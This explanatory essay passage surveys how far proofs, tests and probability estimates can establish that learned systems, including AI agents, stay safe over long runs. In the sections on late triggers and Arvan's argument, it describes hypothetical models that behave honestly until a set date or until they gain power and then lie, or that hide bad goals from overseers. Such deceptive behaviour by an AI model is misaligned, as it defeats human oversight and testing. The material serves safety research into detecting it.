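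One test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 units each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 round of an annual competition for verification tools, the time limit was 116 seconds per check.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools. The leading ones first calculate bounds on the output for the whole range of inputs, much as in the invoice example. If the bounds are too loose, they split the problem, for instance into the cases where a certain unit does and doesn't return 0, and calculate new bounds for each part.

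The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, a tool that its developers created in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The networks differ enormously in size, and so do the properties:

| Benchmark | Parameters | What a tool tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
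| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | A controller keeps a simulated drone stable throughout a given region |
| cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | A controlled system that starts in a safe set of states stays there |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | A sentence keeps its label when its wording changes slightly |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice to an aircraft is acceptable for a whole range of situations |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | An image keeps its label when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 |
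| VGGNet16 | 138 million | An image keeps its label when some or all of its pixels change |

The scheduling routine, with its few million numbers, is smaller than the largest of these networks. But the proofs about large networks usually cover only images close to one particular image. The safeNLP proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that turns each sentence into the classifier's numerical input.

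The cersyve benchmark comes closest to the owner's problem. Each task combines a controller, a model of the system it controls, and a network that marks certain states as safe. A tool has to prove that every marked state obeys the constraints and that every step from a marked state leads to a marked state. This is a proof by invariant, with a trained network as the invariant. The tool checks only one step from each marked state, so the length of the run doesn't matter. However, the systems have only two to six state variables, and the proof holds only within a bounded set of states.

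A similar proof for the scheduling routine would have to show that, for every inbox and every amount already spent, the next payment fits within the remaining budget. The check against *spent* makes this trivial to prove. Without it, the tool would have to prove it from the routine's numbers.

A verifier is itself a program and may have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. Ladner and colleagues usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can detect a false proof of safety only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Rounding is another problem, because many tools reason about exact numbers while computers round them. As a longer-term goal, the organisers want tools to output proofs that others can check, as proof-carrying code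 requires.

The competition also gives an idea of the trade-offs involved in provability. Konstantin Kaulen contributed six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. One labelled 57 per cent of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was both correct and stable for only 35 per cent. Across all six networks, 5 per cent of the 60,000 checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

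### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to shorten proofs by first working out what algorithm a network had learned. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. They paid more attention to larger numbers and copied the numbers that received the most attention.

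The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible sequences, which takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues instead analysed attention and copying separately, so they had to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. This took about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. An even shorter proof, of about $2^{21}$ operations, guaranteed only 70.2 per cent.

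The guarantees weaken because parts of each network have no known explanation. These parts have little effect in practice, but a proof has to assume their worst possible effect. When several of them act together, the worst cases add up, and the guarantee can become too weak to be useful.

For a forbidden act, 95.3 per cent is far too low, because it leaves nearly 800,000 sequences on which the network might do anything. A proof that rules out an overspend would have to cover every sequence, and so far that has required the long method.

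Later work improved the explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that a better explanation of how some small networks work led to shorter proofs and stronger guarantees. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) deals with MLP layers, a standard component of transformers that Gross and colleagues had left out. It aims for proofs whose length grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

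*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets out rules for extending such guarantees to trained transformers on the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, two early language models. The rules rely on how a transformer repeatedly rescales its internal numbers. After rescaling, $d$ numbers have an average of 0 and their squares add up to $d$, so none can be larger than $\sqrt{d-1}$. This limits how far errors can grow from layer to layer. The guarantees cover only inputs close to one already analysed.

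### Guaranteed Safe AI

A proof about the payment code establishes which orders it sends, but the owner wants to know what will happen to her money. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes basing every guarantee on three components. A world model describes how the system's acts affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

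The world model doesn't have to be complete, and it can err on the side of caution. Suppose the bank sometimes carries out an order twice. The firm can use a model in which every order may cost up to double its amount, so the payment code has to count each payment twice. The guarantee then covers a bank that sometimes pays twice, but not one that pays three times.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that such guarantees will work for the most serious threats. He points to the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers verified its software with a tool called PropCheck, but this could not rule out a faulty transistor or guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software, so even perfect software proofs would leave the other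 80 per cent.

Many dangers are also too complicated to model. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require precise data about its initial state, and mapping just a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Even with a proof, someone would have to confirm that the machine they are using matches the one in the proof, which users of an online chatbot cannot do.

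One commenter objected that Dickson had picked a much harder task than the proposals require. A DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens needs a reliable way of recognising their sequences, not a model of the human body. But Dickson had some basis for his reading. He quotes Dalrymple and colleagues as wanting to keep the "risk of harmful applications" below a set bound, and no list of sequences can guarantee that.

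Omohundro replied that we already know the laws of physics relevant to everyday life, and that engineers have formal models for their own fields. Another commenter answered that those models depend heavily on measurements, and that nobody could predict from fundamental physics alone how water freezes under pressure. Omohundro is more convincing when he argues, as CSER did, for designing systems whose safety can be proved. He focuses on infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that limits what AI systems can do.

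This approach has limits even when everything involved is software. A program can come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but one participant in the discussion pointed out that nobody knows how to specify that a program will never trigger an undiscovered bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet.

Dickson's case is strong against guarantees that a system will do no harm of any kind. It is much weaker against a narrow rule such as the spending limit, because the owner can list the assumptions and check most of them:

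| Proved of the program | Assumed of the world |
|---|---|
| *spent* never exceeds the limit | The bank takes exactly the amount on each order, once |
| Every order adds its full amount to *spent* | There are no fees or charges beyond the order |
| No other part of the program can change *spent* | The hardware works, and nobody tampers with the memory |
| Every order the program sends has passed the check | Nobody else can spend from the account |

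The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found in February that formal verification was little used in production AI systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, predicts that AI coding agents will make verification cheaper and more widespread, especially for the infrastructure that AI systems run on. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

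Easier proofs would help with the left-hand column of the table. Dickson expects them to help much less with the right-hand column, where experts have already spent decades trying to model and measure the world. An AI system might prove the payment code correct within minutes, but the owner would still have to ask her bank whether the bank ever charges twice.

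## How much confidence can tests and other evidence short of proof give?

The owner can't get a proof that the scheduling routine will never pay a fraudulent invoice, but she can test it. She disconnects a copy from the bank and gives it simulated weeks of work that mix ordinary invoices with fraudulent ones her accountant has caught before. Then she counts the weeks in which the copy tries to pay a fraudulent invoice.

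Suppose the copy runs for $n$ weeks without trying to pay a fraudster. If the chance of a failure is $p$ per week and the weeks are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. It drops to 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/n$, so $3/n$ is a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 weeks without a failure, the bound is one failure per 1,000 weeks. A routine that failed this often would pay a fraudster in about 5 per cent of years, so if 10,000 firms used it, around 500 would lose money in the first year.

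The bound also assumes that the test weeks resemble the weeks when the firm will use the routine. Fraudsters change their methods, especially once they learn what a popular routine lets through, so a test on last year's frauds is weak evidence of how well the routine will catch next year's.

### What a thousand clean hours are worth

The owner may want a forecast more than a bound. How likely is the routine to keep working? Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, answered this for a program that fails at a constant but unknown rate of $\lambda$ per hour. Such a program gets through $t$ hours without failing with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the tester starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of $\lambda$ as equally plausible, then after $t$ clean hours the chance of $s$ more is

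$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(t+s)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda}=\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

So a system that has run safely for some time has an even chance of running safely for that long again. After 1,000 safe hours, its chance of running safely for the next 10,000 is 1,000/11,000, or about 9 per cent.

Littlewood and Strigini recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they began this work because certain safety-critical systems were required to fail with a probability of less than $10^{-9}$ per hour. By the $3/n$ rule, confirming this for one program would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years. They also considered other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering practice, and found that combining it with tests supports stronger claims, but still far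 weaker ones than the requirement demands.

Butler and Finelli of NASA likewise concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), that statistical methods would need impractically large amounts of testing. They examined a popular workaround in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system acts only when the versions agree. If three versions each fail independently once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can confirm this independence by experiment, because measuring how often the versions fail together would again take billions of hours. Versions may also share weaknesses; for example, three routines trained on the same old invoices would probably miss the same frauds.

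The 9 per cent also depends heavily on the uniform prior, which gives no weight to the program being perfect. Suppose the owner had instead assigned a 1 per cent probability to perfection and spread the other 99 per cent evenly over rates between 0 and 1 failure per hour. A perfect program is certain to run for 1,000 hours without failing, while the average probability for an imperfect one is 1 in 1,000. After the test, the probability that the program is perfect rises from 1 to 91 per cent, and the chance of another 10,000 clean hours is about 92 per cent. Two people who start from different priors can therefore reasonably reach 9 per cent and 92 per cent from the same clean record.

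### When the failure waits for a trigger

If the failure rate is constant, testing a thousand copies for an hour each is as good as testing one copy for a thousand hours. Testers like the first approach because it takes only an hour. The two approaches are no longer equivalent when a failure has a trigger.

The routine triggered by the failure of Pólya's pattern runs more than 900 million checks without a bad payment, and then is certain to make one. A million copies could each run a million checks, a trillion in all, without a bad payment. But every copy would check the same numbers, so running more than one would add no evidence.

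Clean short runs are therefore evidence about later steps only if the tester has some reason to think that later steps resemble earlier ones. Adding a late trigger to the owner's list of possibilities shows what happens to her 91 per cent:

| Possibility | Before the test | Chance of 1,000 clean hours | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The routine never fails | 1% | 100% | about 48% |
| It fails at a constant rate between 0 and 1 per hour | 98% | 0.1% | about 5% |
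| It fails only after a trigger later than hour 1,000 | 1% | 100% | about 48% |

The test has nearly ruled out ordinary faults, but it provides no evidence about whether the routine never fails or fails late. Those two possibilities were equally likely before the test and are still equally likely.

Testers can sometimes skip the long wait. If the trigger is a date, they can set the copy's clock forward. If the agent keeps its progress in a file, as in the version that checks a million numbers a day, they can write 906,000,000 into the file and see the payment on the first day. This is well worth trying, but the tester has to guess which stored value matters, and there may be far too many combinations to try. Some combinations may also be impossible in a real run, so a failure that starts from one could be a false alarm.

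### Rules that agree until a set date

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that testing can never show a language model to be safe. He compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. All the evidence from before that date fits both rules equally well. (The date has now passed, but a later one would serve just as well.)

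Arvan adds that there are infinitely many such rules, and that no safety test has ever put a model in actual control of humanity, so testers have to extrapolate from simulations. He also thinks a model with bad goals would do best to hide them until it could get away with acting on them. He concludes that safety tests can at best create an illusion of safety, and that society should instead treat AI systems as it treats people, with police, armies and social incentives.

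The point about the two rules applies to everything people learn from experience. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman used the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but people still expect the next ones to be green. They also cross bridges, even though a bridge's past behaviour fits the rule "stand until a certain date, then collapse" as well as it fits the rule "stand".

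In terms of probability, both of Arvan's rules predict a clean record with certainty, so the record leaves their relative odds unchanged:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{switches later}\mid\text{clean record})}{\Pr(\text{never switches}\mid\text{clean record})}=\frac{\Pr(\text{switches later})}{\Pr(\text{never switches})}.$$

The right-hand side can be small even if there are infinitely many rival rules. If the first rival has a probability of one in two million and each later rival is half as likely as the one before, their probabilities add up to one in a million. So the dispute is about which rules training makes more likely.

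For the invoice routine, a late switch seems far-fetched. It needs a clock or counter and a second way of behaving, and nothing in the old invoices would lead training to produce either. Arvan's remark about hiding is a better argument where it applies. Plenty of people follow the rule "behave well while anyone could stop you", so it isn't odd in the way grue is. A system that had its own goals and understood its overseers could arrive at this rule by ordinary reasoning, without a built-in date, and would do as well in training as an honest system. Whether training produces such systems is an empirical question, and the existence of infinitely many rules doesn't help to answer it.

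Arvan goes too far when he extends his conclusion to every kind of research. Two rules that agree on every test so far are still different programs, and an engineer may be able to find the difference by reading them. Arvan objects that research into a model's inner workings also covers only a tiny part of the situations the model might meet. His objection applies to an experiment that records what a network does with a few thousand prompts, but not to the proof about the payment code, which covers 1 January of every year.

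An example in *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this difference. ARC is a non-profit research group that looks for ways to deduce what a network will do from its structure. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output over $2^n$ possible inputs is 0, but someone tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. A person who reasons from samples will estimate the average as 1, whereas a person who relies only on deduction has no grounds for extending those 100 outputs to the other inputs and will estimate it as $100/2^n$, which is close to 0.

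Arvan wants us to be as strict as the second person. ARC wants its methods to be equally strict, but it believes, though it has not proved, that if the network really does always output 1, there is a short explanation why, and anyone who had that explanation could deduce the right answer. If ARC is right, we can solve Arvan's problem by finding out why a system has behaved well so far.

### Do most programs stop quickly or never?

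If training picked programs at random, mathematicians could say something about how often a program runs for a long time before acting unsafely. Their results are about when programs halt, but we can apply them to unsafe acts by altering each program to halt at its first unsafe act and otherwise run for ever.

Cristian Calude and Michael Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008) proves that the times at which $N$-bit programs can halt become extremely sparse after about $2^{N+c}$ steps, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the machine. If a program halts after exactly $t$ steps, then $t$ can be described as "the number of steps this program takes", and that description is only about $N$ bits long. Most numbers above $2^{N+c}$ have no description that short, just as most long sequences of coin tosses have no pattern that could be used to shorten them. Only a small fraction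 of those numbers can therefore be halting times.

Calude and Stay get from sparse halting times to a probability by assuming that running times follow some distribution that a computer can calculate. One can then work out a time $T$ such that a program still running at $T$ has less than, say, a one-in-a-million chance of ever halting.

Without that assumption, no procedure could supply such a $T$ for every program length and every level of certainty. There are only $2^N$ programs of $N$ bits, so if fewer than one in $2^N$ of them halts after $T$, none does. $T$ would then be a time limit by which every $N$-bit program that ever halts has halted, and no procedure can compute such a limit for every $N$, just as none can compute the busy beaver numbers.

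The theorem is also no help with runs of any practical length. A routine with three million 16-bit numbers is 48 million bits long, so "late" begins at around step $2^{48{,}000{,}000}$, and any failure within the owner's lifetime would count as early.

*The Halting Problem Is Decidable on a Set of Asymptotic Probability One* (Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov, 2006) proves its result for Turing machines whose tape has a left-hand end, where a run is over if the machine moves off that end. A randomly chosen machine with $n$ states, started at the end of the tape, is equally likely to move left or right at each step as long as it keeps entering states it has not been in before. During that time, its position follows a random walk. In 1921 Pólya proved that a random walk along a line returns to its starting point with probability 1. It also reaches every other point on the line with probability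 1, including the one just past the end of the tape.

If $n$ is large, the machine will nearly always fall off before it enters any state twice. The method is therefore to run the machine until it halts, falls off or repeats a state, and to give up if it repeats a state. As $n$ grows, the share of machines that this settles slowly approaches 100 per cent. By a rough calculation, the method still leaves about 3 per cent of machines with a million states undecided.

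The proof depends on the tape having an end. Alexander Rybalov showed in 2007 that, whatever the machine model, no method can settle the question for a share of machines that approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast.

The bigger problem for the owner is that these easy machines all end their run without ever returning to an earlier state, so they never complete a loop. A program that reads one invoice after another has to loop. Although the method works for nearly all machines, it therefore works for almost none of the machines anybody would want to use.

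Even if 99.9999 per cent of all programs are easy to predict, every program that can schedule invoices may be in the remaining 0.0001 per cent. Training could also make the owner's program easier to predict, if it tends to find regular procedures whose later steps resemble their earlier ones. The owner can't tell which of these is true from the share of all programs that are predictable.

### Betting on programs that never halt

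Someone who can't decide a question can still assign it a probability and keep revising that probability. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that does this for mathematical statements, including statements about programs. Each day it sets prices between $0 and $1 for shares that pay $1 if a given statement is true. These prices serve as its probabilities, so a price of 20 cents for "this routine overspends within a million steps" means a probability of 20 per cent.

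The algorithm sets its prices so that no betting strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

One of the theorems that follow from this bears directly on late failures. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "learning not to anticipate halting". Take an endless list of programs $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ that an efficient procedure can write out, and suppose that none of them ever halts. Let $f$ be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let $\Pr_n$ be the algorithm's probability on day $n$. Then

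$$\Pr\nolimits_n\big(q_n \text{ halts within } f(n) \text{ steps}\big)\to 0 \quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

To see why, suppose the price stayed above 10 cents for infinitely many programs on the list. A trader could sell a share in one of them, wait until the market had established that the program did not halt within $f(n)$ steps, keep the money and repeat this with another program. The profits would grow without limit, which the algorithm doesn't allow. The step limit ensures that every bet gets settled. A bet on whether a program ever halts might stay open for ever if the program never halts and nobody can prove that it doesn't.

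For the owner's purposes, we can replace "halts" with "overspends". Given an endless list of routines that never overspend, the algorithm would eventually assign a low probability to the next one overspending within $f(n)$ steps. This would happen even if none of the routines had a safety proof, and long before the algorithm could have run them for that many steps. Confidence in unproven programs can therefore be reasonable in a precise sense.

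But the theorem doesn't limit how long "eventually" can take. Somebody could replace the algorithm's first trillion days of prices with random numbers, and the theorem would still hold, because nobody can make an unlimited profit in a limited number of days. The owner has to decide about one routine this week. The theorem also assumes that every routine on the list is safe, which is what she wants to find out. If her routine has a late trigger, the algorithm may well give overspending a low probability until shortly before it happens. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed is also far too slow for real questions.

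### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Several research groups have looked for practical ways to estimate how often a model will do something it never does in testing. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. To look for such a model, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest using a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every situation the model might meet, including those in 2032, at least a tiny probability. Testers would then estimate the probability of a catastrophe on that distribution. Their method would have to work for probabilities far below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tests, because testers who see no catastrophe in their sample cannot tell whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or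 $10^{-20}$.

One such method is importance sampling, which tests suspicious cases more often than they occur in reality and then corrects the estimated failure rate for the difference. Suppose one invoice in a million has an unusual account number that makes the routine pay twice. A tester who suspects account numbers could give half of the test invoices such a number. Each failure among them counts as only two millionths of a failure, because these invoices are 500,000 times more common in the test than in reality. A few hundred tests are enough to estimate the true rate of one in a million, provided her suspicion is right.

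Wu and Hilton automated the search for inputs that make a chosen rare token more likely. They used the model's gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. In another method, they took the numbers inside the model just before it picks a token, split each input's set of numbers into two parts, and recombined the parts across inputs as if they were independent. A sample of 65,000 inputs yields about four billion artificial combinations, a few of which may produce the rare token even if no real input in the sample did.

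Researchers tested two kinds of method for estimating how likely a model is to produce a given output. They used three small transformers, each with a budget of 65,536 calls to the model, and ran more than four billion random inputs to find the true probabilities. Both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling, and the searches for suspicious inputs did best. Still, cryptography limits what any efficient search can find, because a program can scramble its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards from a forbidden output to the input that causes it.

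A later comparison, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), reports less impressive results for the searches. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero, which is the worst mistake in a safety test. Wu and Hilton had corrected such zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer testing a new model doesn't have.

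Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. It starts with a population of internal states, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this until some produce it. If one state in ten survives each of six rounds, the estimate is one in a million. The estimates were closer to the truth on average than those of the recombination method, which tended to overestimate, but they varied more and included some large underestimates. Which method scored better depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. An owner who would accept a false alarm to avoid an empty account should prefer the recombination method.

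Developers of deployed models have a related problem, because a model that passes a few hundred tests may go on to answer billions of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried to forecast what happens at that larger scale in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They start with each query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model will misbehave if given that exact query once. This probability can be above zero even if the model refuses every time anyone tries the query. Most of the danger comes from the few queries where $p$ is highest.

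Jones and colleagues convert $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above $\psi$ falls roughly along a straight line, as a branch of statistics called extreme value theory leads one to expect:

$$\log \Pr(\text{score}>\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

A line fitted to the ten highest test scores can be extended to estimate the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

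In one set of experiments, researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and measured how likely Claude models were to give a particular piece of harmful information. Of the forecasts based on 900 queries, 86 per cent came within a factor of ten of the true worst case among 90,000 queries. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

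They also varied the instructions that tell a model what role to play, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. In these tests, forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, though a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it acts freely.

The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so they do not cover users who adapt their attacks. They also extrapolate from few runs to many, not from short runs to long ones, and this limitation matters more for late failures. If the invoice routine picks its actions by a fixed rule and overspends only after 906 million checks, every shorter run has an elicitation probability of exactly zero, so shorter runs provide no trend to extrapolate.

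### Deducing the probability from the network itself

ARC hopes to use a network's structure to estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. *Competing with sampling* gives an idealised example. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Testers can estimate this from about three million samples, one million for each condition, whereas direct sampling would need about $10^{18}$. Butler and Finelli refused to accept the same multiplication for separately written programs. ARC's version is sound only if an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, and showing this is the hard part.

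*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a deduction of this sort for simple layered networks. The method starts with a mathematical summary of all possible inputs, consisting of their averages, how they vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve. It then calculates how each layer changes that summary, without running any inputs through the network.

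Wu and colleagues used a new method to estimate how often an output would exceed a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. They limited the computation to what about 5,700 samples would take. With that many samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero when the true probability is below about one in 5,700. The new method's error stayed under 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, and it beat every other method in the comparison until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,700.

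However, these networks were untrained, with random weights, and the calculation exploits that randomness. Wu and colleagues describe trained networks as a key challenge, and expect that a method for them would need a record of how training proceeded, to separate the structure that training put in from what is still random. Depth also causes problems, since the most detailed version of their method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers.

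None of these methods has yet dealt with a long run:

| | Systems | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Trained transformers with 1, 2 or 4 layers | One token, after an input of 21 to 34 tokens |
| Parulekar and Liu | The same transformers | One token |
| Jones and colleagues | Claude models | One answer to one query |
| Wu and colleagues | Random networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers | One pass |

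Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviour people worry about is more likely to involve long stretches of text or interaction with the outside world. Parulekar and Liu describe two newer methods, by Dorman and colleagues and by Angell and colleagues (both 2026), that deal with whole answers instead of single tokens. Angell and colleagues steer a copy of a model towards harmful text, sample from the copy, and correct for the steering to estimate how often the original would produce such text.

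*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks that the Alignment Research Center published in January 2026, gives an idea of how quickly deduction gets harder as a run gets longer. Some of the networks read a list of numbers one at a time, updating a small memory at each step, and then have to identify the second-largest. They are miniature versions of a program that runs for many steps, and the researchers want to know how often a network gets the answer right.

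A network with 10 parameters is enough for a list of two numbers. ARC's researchers worked through every case by hand and deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate they measured. For three numbers, the network has 32 parameters. They could use its symmetries to get an estimate about as efficiently as by sampling, and they think they more or less understand the network.

The network for ten numbers has 432 parameters, runs for ten steps and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The researchers worked out what several of its 16 memory units do. One keeps track of the largest number up to the step before last. But most of the others are too entangled to explain this way, and checking every case is infeasible because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy by deduction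 as efficiently as by sampling.

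## Do today's learned systems become unsafe only after long runs?

Agents built on language models fail more often in long runs than in short ones, and some of their late failures are unsafe. In most of the recorded cases, the agent either had more chances to go wrong or was misled by earlier mistakes in its own log. Experiments on long runs have not found a system whose unsafe behaviour depended on a trigger that occurs only far into a run, but they have been too short to find most such triggers.

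### Three explanations for a late failure

Suppose the firm's agent handles invoices correctly for 80,000 steps and then pays a fraudster. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The agent has the same small chance of failing at every step, and its luck ran out.
- The agent has gradually changed, because every step adds to the text and notes that it reads before the next one.
- The agent contains a trigger, and it could not fail until the trigger occurred.

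If the chance of failure is a constant $p$ per step, then

$$\Pr(\text{failure within } n \text{ steps})=1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ = 1/100,000, the agent has about a 1 per cent chance of failing within 1,000 steps, 10 per cent within 10,000 and 63 per cent within 100,000. The agent itself does not change during the run, so if it reaches step 100,000 without failing, its chance of failing in the next 100,000 steps is again about 63 per cent. The fault is present from the first step, but a test of 1,000 steps will miss it about 99 times out of 100.

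We can tell the explanations apart by the hazard, which is the chance that an agent fails at a given step if it hasn't failed before. The hazard is flat if the chance of failure is constant, rises if accumulating text causes the failures, and stays at zero before jumping if a trigger causes them. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) estimates a hazard for episodes of up to 20 steps, but the event it measures is an agent's first "claim", which ends the episode. Its statistical model gives each step its own baseline risk, so the risk can rise or fall during an episode.

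Testers can also clear the agent's log at step 50,000. If the hazard drops back to its starting level, the log had raised it, and giving a long log to a fresh copy should raise the hazard at once. If the chance of failure is constant, neither change will affect it. If the trigger is a step count stored outside the log, clearing the log won't prevent the failure, but every copy will fail at the same step.

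Pooling results from different agents or tasks can be misleading. Suppose agents fail in 1 per cent of weeks at 50 firms with easy invoices, and in 20 per cent of weeks at another 50 firms with hard ones. In the first week, the average failure rate is 10.5 per cent. After 20 weeks, nearly all the agents that have not yet failed are at the firms with easy invoices, so the average rate among the remaining agents is about 1.3 per cent. The risk at each firm has stayed the same, although the falling average makes agents appear to get safer with experience.

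### What METR's time horizons show

This problem has complicated the best-known measurements of long tasks, which come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) rates each agent by its 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The horizon of the leading agents had been doubling about every 207 days. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's chart of current results, Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in May 2026. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

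In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents might fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task, much as radioactive atoms decay. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would then succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99.9 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 83 seconds. Most of these failures would be unfinished work rather than unsafe acts, but the calculation shows that a long time horizon is far from a guarantee of safety.

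If the hazard is constant, the 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. METR found it was only a quarter to a sixth. Ord later changed his mind and argued in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that METR's curve can't establish that either. The curve compares different tasks, so it has the same problem as the example of the firms with easy and hard invoices. If the 80 per cent horizon is less than a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

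Zhao proposes comparing repeated runs of the same task. Let $S(t)$ be the chance that one run succeeds on a task that takes a person time $t$. In Zhao's model, the chance that two separate runs both succeed is

$$S(2^{1/k}\,t),$$

where $k=1$ means a constant hazard, $k>1$ a rising one and $k<1$ a falling one. With a constant hazard, two one-hour runs are as likely to both succeed as one two-hour run is to succeed, because the agent is exposed to the same risk for the same total time. If the hazard rises, the two short runs are the better bet.

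When Zhao applied this to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In an older release of the data, the results for five leading models suggested a rising one. In a newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also assumes that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer, which METR's data can't confirm. Even clear evidence that $k>1$ might only mean that human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI system. Researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths to settle the matter.

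Studies that count an agent's own steps come closer to this. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) first assumes that each step succeeds with probability $q$ and that any error ruins the task. An agent can then complete $\ln s/\ln q$ steps with probability $s$. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent, 693. But the paper reports that real models do not keep a constant accuracy over long tasks, and that they can sometimes correct their mistakes.

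*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs. On an agentic task, every model fell from near-perfect success to almost none within 16 steps. Limiting how much earlier text a model could read made the decline steeper, and Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters more than the length of the text. But an agent that can't see its earlier work may lack information it needs, so the experiment doesn't show that accumulated text is harmless.

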